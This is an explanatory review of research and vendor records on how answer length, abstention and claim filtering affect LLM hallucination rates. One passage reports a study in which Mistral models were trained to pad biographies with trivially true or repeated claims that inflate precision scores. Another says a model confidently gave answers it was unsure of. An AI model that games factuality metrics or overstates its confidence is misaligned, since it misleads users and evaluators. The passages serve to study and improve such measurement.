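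A biography prompt lets the model choose which details to include, so a shorter biography can omit the uncertain ones. In the satire test, the user chooses the subject and the doubtful claim is itself the answer, so shortening the answer can't remove it. A short answer instead omits the explanation that the question is mistaken.

Counting failed responses and counting false claims can give opposite results about brevity. Suppose that a brief response that fails the satire test makes one false claim ("Italy"), while a longer one that fails makes five, about the troops, the plan, its name and the two leaders behind it. GPT-4o fails 37% of the time when asked to be brief and 26% when unrestricted, so 100 questions would produce 37 false claims in brief responses and 130 in unrestricted ones. Brevity would make more responses fail but reduce the number of false claims by more than two thirds.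 The figure of five is invented, since Phare doesn't count claims, but responses that elaborate on a false premise do contain more false claims.

The ranges of length hardly overlap either. A model given two or three sentences instead of a few words has room to correct the user, while extending an answer from 100 words to 500 mostly makes room for more details. Truthfulness could therefore improve with length at first and decline later, even for the same question. To find the turning point, one could ask a model the same questions at 5, 20, 100 and 500 words, with and without a false premise, and report the share of claims that are false and the share of responses that accept the premise.

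Neither experiment measures a floor on hallucination. A model that always declined to answer would pass the whole satire test. In the 500-word biographies, 9.5% of GPT-4o's claims were false, but it may have known enough to make fewer errors.

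## Experiments in which models drop or blur uncertain claims

To find out how accurate a model could be with the knowledge it already has, researchers let it revise its own answer by deleting the claims it doubts or replacing them with vaguer ones. Both changes make the answer less informative, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show that a method works well. A model that halves its error rate by deleting half of its claims may only have moved along its frontier, the curve of the best trade-offs it can make between error and content. A method improves the frontier only if the model makes fewer errors at the same level of content.

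### Measuring error against retained information

A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off for long answers. An evaluator splits an answer into atomic claims, asks the model how confident it is in each, and deletes every claim whose confidence is below a threshold. The risk is the share of the remaining claims that are false, and the coverage is the share of the content that remains. Raising the threshold traces the curve. For the earlier list of six claims about the botanist, keeping only the most certain one lowers the expected risk from 17.7% to 1%. The area under the curve adds up the risk over the range of coverage, so a smaller area means a better trade-off.

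Word count is a poor measure of coverage because a vague claim can take more words than a precise one. "She was born in the nineteenth century" is longer than "She was born in 1871" but gives much less information. Counting claims has the same weakness, which a model can exploit. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one version of Mistral-7B to fill biographies with obvious statements and another to repeat its safest statements. On Min and colleagues' automatic check, ordinary Mistral biographies had a precision of 54%, the obvious ones 83% and the repetitive ones 78%. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, reached 82% with obvious statements.

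Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before fact-checking. It picks the most informative set in which no claim follows from another, and it ignores claims that would be true of almost anybody, such as "this person breathes". After filtering, the ordinary biographies scored 50%, the obvious ones 36% and the repetitive ones 22%. GPT-2's obvious biographies scored below 1%.

Core decides which claims count towards precision. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how much each claim says, by how many entities it rules out:

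I(c) = 1 − log |E_c| / log |E|.

E is the set of all entities of the same kind as the subject, and E_c is the set of those for which the claim would be true. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim true of everyone scores zero. The score is also the share of the bits needed to identify the subject that the claim provides. Identifying one of these people takes 23.6 bits, and knowing that the person was born in London provides 9.2 of them. Coverage is the total score of the claims in the revised answer divided by the total for the original.

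The scores are rough for single claims. When Goren and colleagues compared 500 of them with scores based on an AI agent's web research, the average difference was 0.135, more than the gap between the scores for London and England. The errors mostly cancel out over many claims, with an average signed difference of only 0.027, so the measure is better suited to comparing methods over many answers than to judging one answer. It also counts false claims the same as true ones. A biography that wrongly places a birth in London loses 0.39 when the model deletes the error, so coverage can fall without any loss of accurate information.

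### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

Goren and colleagues call their method Selective Abstraction. The same model carries out every step:

1. It writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, such as "born in March 1871", "born in 1871" and "born in the 1870s", and rates those too.
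4. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version qualifies.
5. It rebuilds the answer from the claims it has kept.

The steps mostly worked as intended. In a manual check of 582 vaguer versions, 96% were less specific than the previous version and followed from it. Rebuilding preserved about 96% of the selected claims.

The tests covered five models and two benchmarks, the 183 biographies from Min and colleagues' test and 76 questions from LongFact, a collection that spans 38 subjects. An AI agent looked for support for each claim in Wikipedia. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100:

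| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, blurring | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Blurring beat deletion every time, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest improvement was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. Selective Abstraction was only 7% to 8% better on average than a simpler procedure in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once instead of producing a series of versions, so most of the benefit seems to come from letting the model be vague about individual claims.

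Goren and colleagues also report individual points on the curves, measured on ten biographies per model:

| Confidence threshold | gpt-oss-120b, risk | gpt-oss-120b, coverage | gpt-oss-20b, risk | gpt-oss-20b, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 100% | 91.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 76.0% | 92.3% | 80.0% | 62.7% |
| 50 | 70.9% | 83.6% | 75.0% | 46.6% |
| 80 | 64.2% | 75.8% | 63.9% | 35.9% |

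At a threshold of 80, a well-calibrated model would get at most 20% of its remaining claims wrong, but nearly two thirds of the remaining claims here lacked support. Some of the unsupported claims may be true but missing from Wikipedia, though the models were also clearly overconfident. GPT-5.2's much smaller areas suggest that stronger models have far less to correct.

One answer by gpt-oss-120b, about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, had a risk of 26%, which fell to 14% at 83% coverage and to 6% at 47% coverage. A biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b had an initial risk of 70%. With a threshold of 75, the risk fell to 38%, but the biography still gave a date of death ten years too late. With a threshold of 98, the risk was 17% and the coverage 18%, and the biography replaced the date with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

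The way Goren and colleagues calculate risk slightly favors blurring over deletion. If three of ten claims are false, deleting two of those leaves one error in eight claims, or 12.5%, while replacing them with vague but true claims leaves one in ten, or 10%. This happens because a vague claim adds little to coverage but counts as a full claim in the risk. Weighting the risk by information as well would remove this advantage, but blurring would probably still perform better because it keeps information that deletion removes.

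It is less certain whether readers would prefer the blurred answers. Three AI judges compared 100 pairs of original and blurred answers without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the blurred answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21. In the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, however, the majority preferred the original in 12 and the blurred answer in only 3, often because both were about equally correct and the original gave more information.

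### A guarantee for the whole answer

As the table shows, users can't infer from a threshold of 80 how many errors to expect. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) choose the threshold so that users can predict how often errors will occur. They borrow from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin of safety.

Suppose someone has checked a model's answers to 99 questions. Each answer has a safe threshold, the lowest above which every remaining claim is true. To have 80% of answers free of errors, one sorts the 99 safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 80th. If a new question is of the same kind as the others, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions below, between or above the sorted thresholds. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the chosen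 threshold, in which case the filtered answer contains no false claim. In general, with n checked answers and an allowed failure rate α, the chosen threshold is number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the sorted list.

Filtering out uncertain claims raised the share of GPT-4's answers that were fully correct from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The filtered answers kept most of their claims.

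The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, because the threshold can rise until almost nothing is left, and an empty answer counts as correct. Better scores only reduce how much the filter has to delete. The method therefore picks a point on the model's existing tradeoff between correctness and detail, without improving that tradeoff.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If users ask about famous people and obscure botanists equally often, it could be met with flawless answers to 95% of the questions about famous people and 65% of those about botanists. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits later work by Cherian and colleagues (2024) with extending the guarantee to separate groups of questions.

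A more basic problem is that new questions may differ from the checked ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) points out that different phrasing or a change of model can break the assumption behind the proof. Goren and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used a similar procedure to aim for a chosen share of false claims. The actual share came close to the target on questions from the same benchmark. When they set the thresholds on LongFact and applied them to biographies, the results were worse but still broadly in line with the targets.

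### Training models to hold back

Filtering takes extra steps for every answer, so other researchers train models to leave out doubtful claims from the start. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user state what share of the claims should be correct. To make training examples, they had Mistral-7B write a biography and score each claim by the probability it assigned to the answer "True". They then deleted the lowest-scored claims, one at a time, until the remaining claims met the target when checked against Wikipedia. Each example therefore loses as few claims as possible for its target, given the model's ranking. Biographies of 450 people, with targets from 10% to 100%, gave 3,302 training examples.

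On 183 other people, the share of biographies that met the target was:

| Target | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Stating the accuracy target made no useful difference without training. After training, 23.6% of outputs (about 43 biographies) contained only verified facts when the target was 100%. The control is still crude, though. A biography with no errors also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% would have met that target almost twice as often by asking for 100%.

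Most of this change is movement along the trade-off between precision and the number of claims. Gong and colleagues plot one against the other and find that the trained model is at least as precise as the prompted one at every number of claims, but they describe the gap as "not large". They count all claims equally, regardless of how much information each carries, and they tested only one small model, on biographies.

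Other methods use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers, and the reward has to balance precision against content. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a weighted sum that includes precision and recall. Of the two botanist biographies in the first section, the long one scores higher on these two terms unless precision is weighted at least 1.8 times as heavily as recall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewards precision, the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and an AI judge's preference for the answer over a reference answer. It reported gains in both precision and the number of supported claims, which would improve the frontier itself.

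Those gains have not been reproduced so far. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated this method and four others. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On general factual questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The models mostly gave shorter answers. This is weak evidence against the original result, because the repeat used only a tenth of the original training steps.

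Amatya and colleagues then trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the five methods. They conclude that none significantly outperformed the untrained model, although they mention two exceptions in the long-answer results. They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the reward above. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points across the methods that gave long answers. The choice of evidence source or AI judge changed the scores more than any training method did, so small published gains in precision deserve little confidence.

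Results for short answers are more encouraging. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, give a model up to one point for a correct answer, with less for a vaguer one, zero for declining and minus one for an error. Their precision and recall figures for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, imply these results per 100 questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
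| Untrained model | 53.5 | 46.5 | 0 |
| Untrained, with a confidence threshold | 39.5 | 24.6 | 35.9 |
| Untrained, with eight example answers in the prompt | 46.1 | 24.5 | 29.4 |
| Trained with InFact | 47.2 | 20.1 | 32.7 |

After training, the model gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 26 fewer wrong ones. It also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either untrained model that could decline, so training made it better at choosing which questions to decline, not just more cautious. The test doesn't show whether this carries over to the claims in a biography.

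### Why models answer when they should decline

If training can improve a model's choice of which questions to answer so much, the untrained model probably has information about its own ignorance that it fails to use. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer and questions about texts that didn't contain the answer. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of a refusal, such as "I don't know". The higher-scoring option matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

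The models favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. But in about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was higher for the answerable one, so the models contained information about which questions they could answer.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or decline to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Making the declining components up to three times as strong traded one kind of error for the other, reducing answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raising refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

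Reading the components separately worked better. A small network trained on their activity made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves. It declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions that received an answer fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%, so most of the gain came from answering questions the models had needlessly declined. The network also improved decisions on two question sets outside its training data.

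The study covers only questions that nobody could answer from the material given. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the same components give any warning of other kinds of error, such as a wrong birth year for the botanist.

### What moves the frontier

A risk-coverage curve depends on how well the model ranks its claims and on what it may do with the doubtful ones. Goren and colleagues varied both for gpt-oss-120b's biographies. The areas under the curve, again multiplied by 100, were:

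| Source of confidence | Deleting | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the words in each claim | 71.5 | 52.3 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 60.4 | 44.6 |

Blurring reduced the area by about 26% with either source of confidence, and using the better source reduced it by about 15% whether claims were dropped or blurred. Both changes improve the frontier the model actually reaches. A third source, the probability that the model calls a claim true, did worst and ranked false claims above true ones more often than not. Gong and colleagues used this kind of score to build their training data, which may have limited their results, though they used a different model.

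These revisions give the model no new facts. Blurring helps because the model often knows part of a fact, such as the decade of the botanist's birth, and deleting the claim discards that part. Once a model ranks its claims as well as its memory allows and states each one as precisely as it can support, further caution can improve accuracy only by reducing content.

More reasoning before answering sometimes works better than revising the answer afterward. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's risk on the ten biographies from 91.8% to 80.1%. Blurring at a threshold of 20 lowered the risk to 80.0% in about the same time, but it removed 37% of the information in the original answer. For gpt-oss-120b, more reasoning lowered the risk by less than two points, while blurring at a threshold of 80 lowered it by almost 17 points and kept three quarters of the information.

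## What records of deployed models show about length, abstention and error

The best current models may make far fewer errors than the models in these experiments, some of which were several years old. For newer models, we depend mostly on records published by developers and testing companies. These usually compare many models on one task without varying the length of each model's answers. The models differ in size, training and web access, and the automatic graders make mistakes, so a record rarely shows why one model does better than another. It can still show that an error rate measured on older models was not a floor, if at least one model has a lower rate under the same conditions.

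### Claims in ordinary conversations

People use chatbots for much more than the biographies and trivia that benchmarks test. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,000 English-language conversations from a collection of over a million real exchanges with ChatGPT, excluding mathematics and programming. Only 33.5% of users' messages explicitly asked for information, while 18.8% asked for creative writing and 15.8% for editing.

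ChatGPT's replies averaged 219 words. One automatic method found 4.1 factual claims per reply and another found 12.0. (The dataset's total of 121,905 claims combines both counts, so it can include the same claim twice.) A reply of this length would contain about 49 claims if it were as dense as the ChatGPT biographies in the first section. Some of the gap comes from different ways of counting, but an ordinary reply probably has far fewer facts per word than a biography, so a model is less likely to run out of facts.

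Many of these claims are too trivial to check. For a cautious estimate, Joko and colleagues multiplied the share of conversations containing any claim by the share of claims that human annotators thought worth checking. This gave 18% of conversations with one method and 51% with the other. An automatic count gave a figure as high as 76%. Such claims also appear when users haven't asked for facts. When a user asked for a fake lawsuit about a punch in an Ontario park, ChatGPT cited a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist. Joko and colleagues did not measure how many of the claims were false.

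### False claims in long answers

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. A chart from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives both error rates and the number of correct claims per answer. From these we can estimate the number of false claims:

| Model | Share of claims false | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer (estimated) | Answers with a major error |
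|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.0 | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.3 | 4.8% |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. Both newer models make fewer claims, so they might simply leave out more of the doubtful ones. To match gpt-5-main, GPT-4o would have to drop about 1.3 claims per answer, and 30% of those would have to be false. A model that estimates its own uncertainty fairly well might do that. To match gpt-5-thinking, o3 would also have to drop about 1.3 claims per answer, but 61% of those would have to be false, when only 13% of all its claims are false. Greater caution alone is therefore a less likely explanation for gpt-5-thinking's results, and the model seems to be more accurate too.

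Without web access, the differences were larger. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, 24.2% of o3's claims were false on the biography test by Min and colleagues, compared with 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking. But GPT-4o, which is older than o3, had a rate of 5.6%, and its successor gpt-5-main had 6.9%. The chart doesn't include the number of claims per answer, so some of these differences could come from shorter or vaguer biographies. We also can't measure the effect of web search by comparing this chart with the first, because the prompts were different.

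Even figures for the same model can differ between reports. The news site Aigazine, citing the later GPT-5.2 system card, reports that GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of its answers. The corresponding rates in the table are 4.5% and 4.8%, so the prompts or the grading must have changed. In the later system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking had lower rates than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures, 0.8% and 5.8%.

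OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. One set consists of conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, which favors a new model. If two models each get a random tenth of all questions wrong, the first will probably fail most of a test built from its own errors, while the second will fail about a tenth of it. The other two sets, on fact-heavy and high-stakes questions, showed about the same improvement, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

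Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation either. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If its answers to the factual prompts were also a fifth shorter but its claims were no more accurate, the share of false claims would not change, and the share of answers with an error would fall by at most about a fifth.

OpenAI ran several models on HealthBench at different levels of verbosity and found that longer answers scored higher, because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI now subtracts about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers.

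OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on conversations that users had flagged. The two models' HealthBench answers were almost equally long, averaging 1,760 and 1,764 characters.

### Summary length and hallucination

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* lists answer length next to the hallucination rate. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting hallucinations, asks each model to summarize short documents concisely, most of them news articles. Vectara then uses a detection model to judge whether each summary is consistent with its document. The August 12, 2025 version covers 161 models and calculates their rates on 831 documents that all of them summarized.

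The correlation between average summary length and hallucination rate across these models is only 0.13, and it falls to 0.06 without QwQ-32B-Preview, whose summaries averaged 201.5 words. From the quarter of models with the lowest hallucination rates to the quarter with the highest, the average lengths are 77, 81, 81 and 89 words. We would expect a small rise even if every claim were equally reliable, because the leaderboard counts whole summaries rather than individual claims.

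Model size matters much more, at least among small models. The Qwen2.5 models come from one family and wrote summaries of similar length:

| Parameters | Hallucination rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.2% | 72.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.8% | 70.7 |
| 3 billion | 7.0% | 70.4 |
| 7 billion | 2.8% | 71.0 |
| 14 billion | 4.2% | 74.8 |
| 32 billion | 3.0% | 67.9 |
| 72 billion | 4.3% | 80.0 |

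Despite the weak correlation across models, asking any one of them for a longer summary could still raise its hallucination rate. If 20 extra words raised every model's rate by one point, but the more accurate models also tended to write longer summaries, the two effects could cancel out across models. The lengths also varied too little to provide much evidence, since about nine in ten models averaged between 60 and 110 words. And writing a plain summary doesn't involve correcting a false premise, the task on which brevity did harm in the Phare benchmark.

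Vectara has since replaced this test with a harder one, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The prompt limits the summary to 20% of the article's length and gives the model a set sentence to use if it declines. Hallucination rates were generally higher for longer articles. Longer articles are harder to summarize, but the cap also allows longer summaries for them, so we can't separate the two effects.

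The choice of test can change the results more than the choice of model. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on the old leaderboard and more than 10% on the new one. The order of the models can change too. On the old leaderboard, GPT-4o had a lower rate (1.5%) than DeepSeek's R1-0528 (7.7%). The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which uses a different grader and different tasks, gives 15.85% for a version of GPT-4o and 9.78% for R1-0528.

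### Right, wrong and declined answers

Nearly all models on the old Vectara leaderboard summarized almost every document, so we can learn little about abstention from it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures abstention directly. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer from memory. Ordinary accuracy scoring rewards guessing, so *AA-Omniscience* subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining.

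Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 79% right and a score of 67. These figures imply that it got about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% were partial answers or refusals. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't fully right. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, although it got only about 12% of all questions wrong.

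Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they got at most 4% of all questions wrong. They also got fewer right. Neither has one of the top three scores, the lowest of which is 64, so with a 4% hallucination rate they got at most about 65% of questions right. If a Gemini 4 model did reach 65%, it would score higher than Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 1.3 points.

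LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index*, at 8%. On an earlier version of the page, a model with a billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models this small can't know the answers to many expert questions, so they must be declining most of them.

### Has the trade-off improved?

To see whether newer models have a better trade-off, we have to compare errors at the same abstention rate. This is difficult because abstention rates can differ widely between models. In the SimpleQA figures from the first section, which OpenAI published in September 2025, o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, were about equally accurate, but the share of questions declined rose from 1% to 52%.

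If o4-mini had also declined 52 of every 100 questions, chosen at random, it would have had about 12 right answers and 36 wrong ones, much worse than the newer model's 22 and 26. If all 52 had been questions it would have got wrong, it would have had 24 right and 24 wrong, slightly better than the newer model. No real model chooses that well, so the newer one probably had a better trade-off, but the figures don't prove it.

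The change on the Omniscience benchmark is too large for this objection to account for. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero. It got 54% of the questions right, so it got about 41% wrong and left about 5% unanswered or partly answered. If it had declined another 4%, all of them questions it got wrong, it would have left about 9% unanswered or partly answered and still got about 37% wrong. A year later, Fable 5.2 also left 9% unanswered or partly answered, but it got 12% wrong.

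The two results come from different versions of the benchmark. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. Models might also have seen the published questions in training, but that seems to matter little, because average scores across 86 models on the public and private questions were within 0.2 points of each other.

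So the 2025 trade-off between errors and abstention described that year's models and wasn't a floor. The same is probably true of the risk-coverage curves in the previous section, since they too come from particular models. This is compatible with the memory bounds, which allow fewer errors when a model stores more bits about the relevant facts. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's high accuracy might come from its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters.

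A better trade-off doesn't always require a larger model. On Vectara's old leaderboard, some pairs of older and newer models had similar answer rates and summary lengths:

| Older and newer model | Hallucination rate | Average length in words | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9% → 4.0% | 85 → 85 | 99.9% → 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, its 002 version | 6.6% → 3.4% | 63 → 59 | 99.9% → 99.9% |
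| DeepSeek V2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% → 5.5% | 83 → 78 | 100% → 98.7% |

The two Llama models are the same size, so the improvement probably comes from changes in design or training. DeepSeek's newer model was worse. Progress on the harder Vectara test also looks modest. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% in November 2025. CodingFleet (2026), a vendor that republishes Vectara's figures, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0% in May 2026.

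Some new releases only move along the existing trade-off between abstention and error. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model released after Claude Fable 5, was more prone to hallucination than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, so it could have avoided at least some of its errors by declining.
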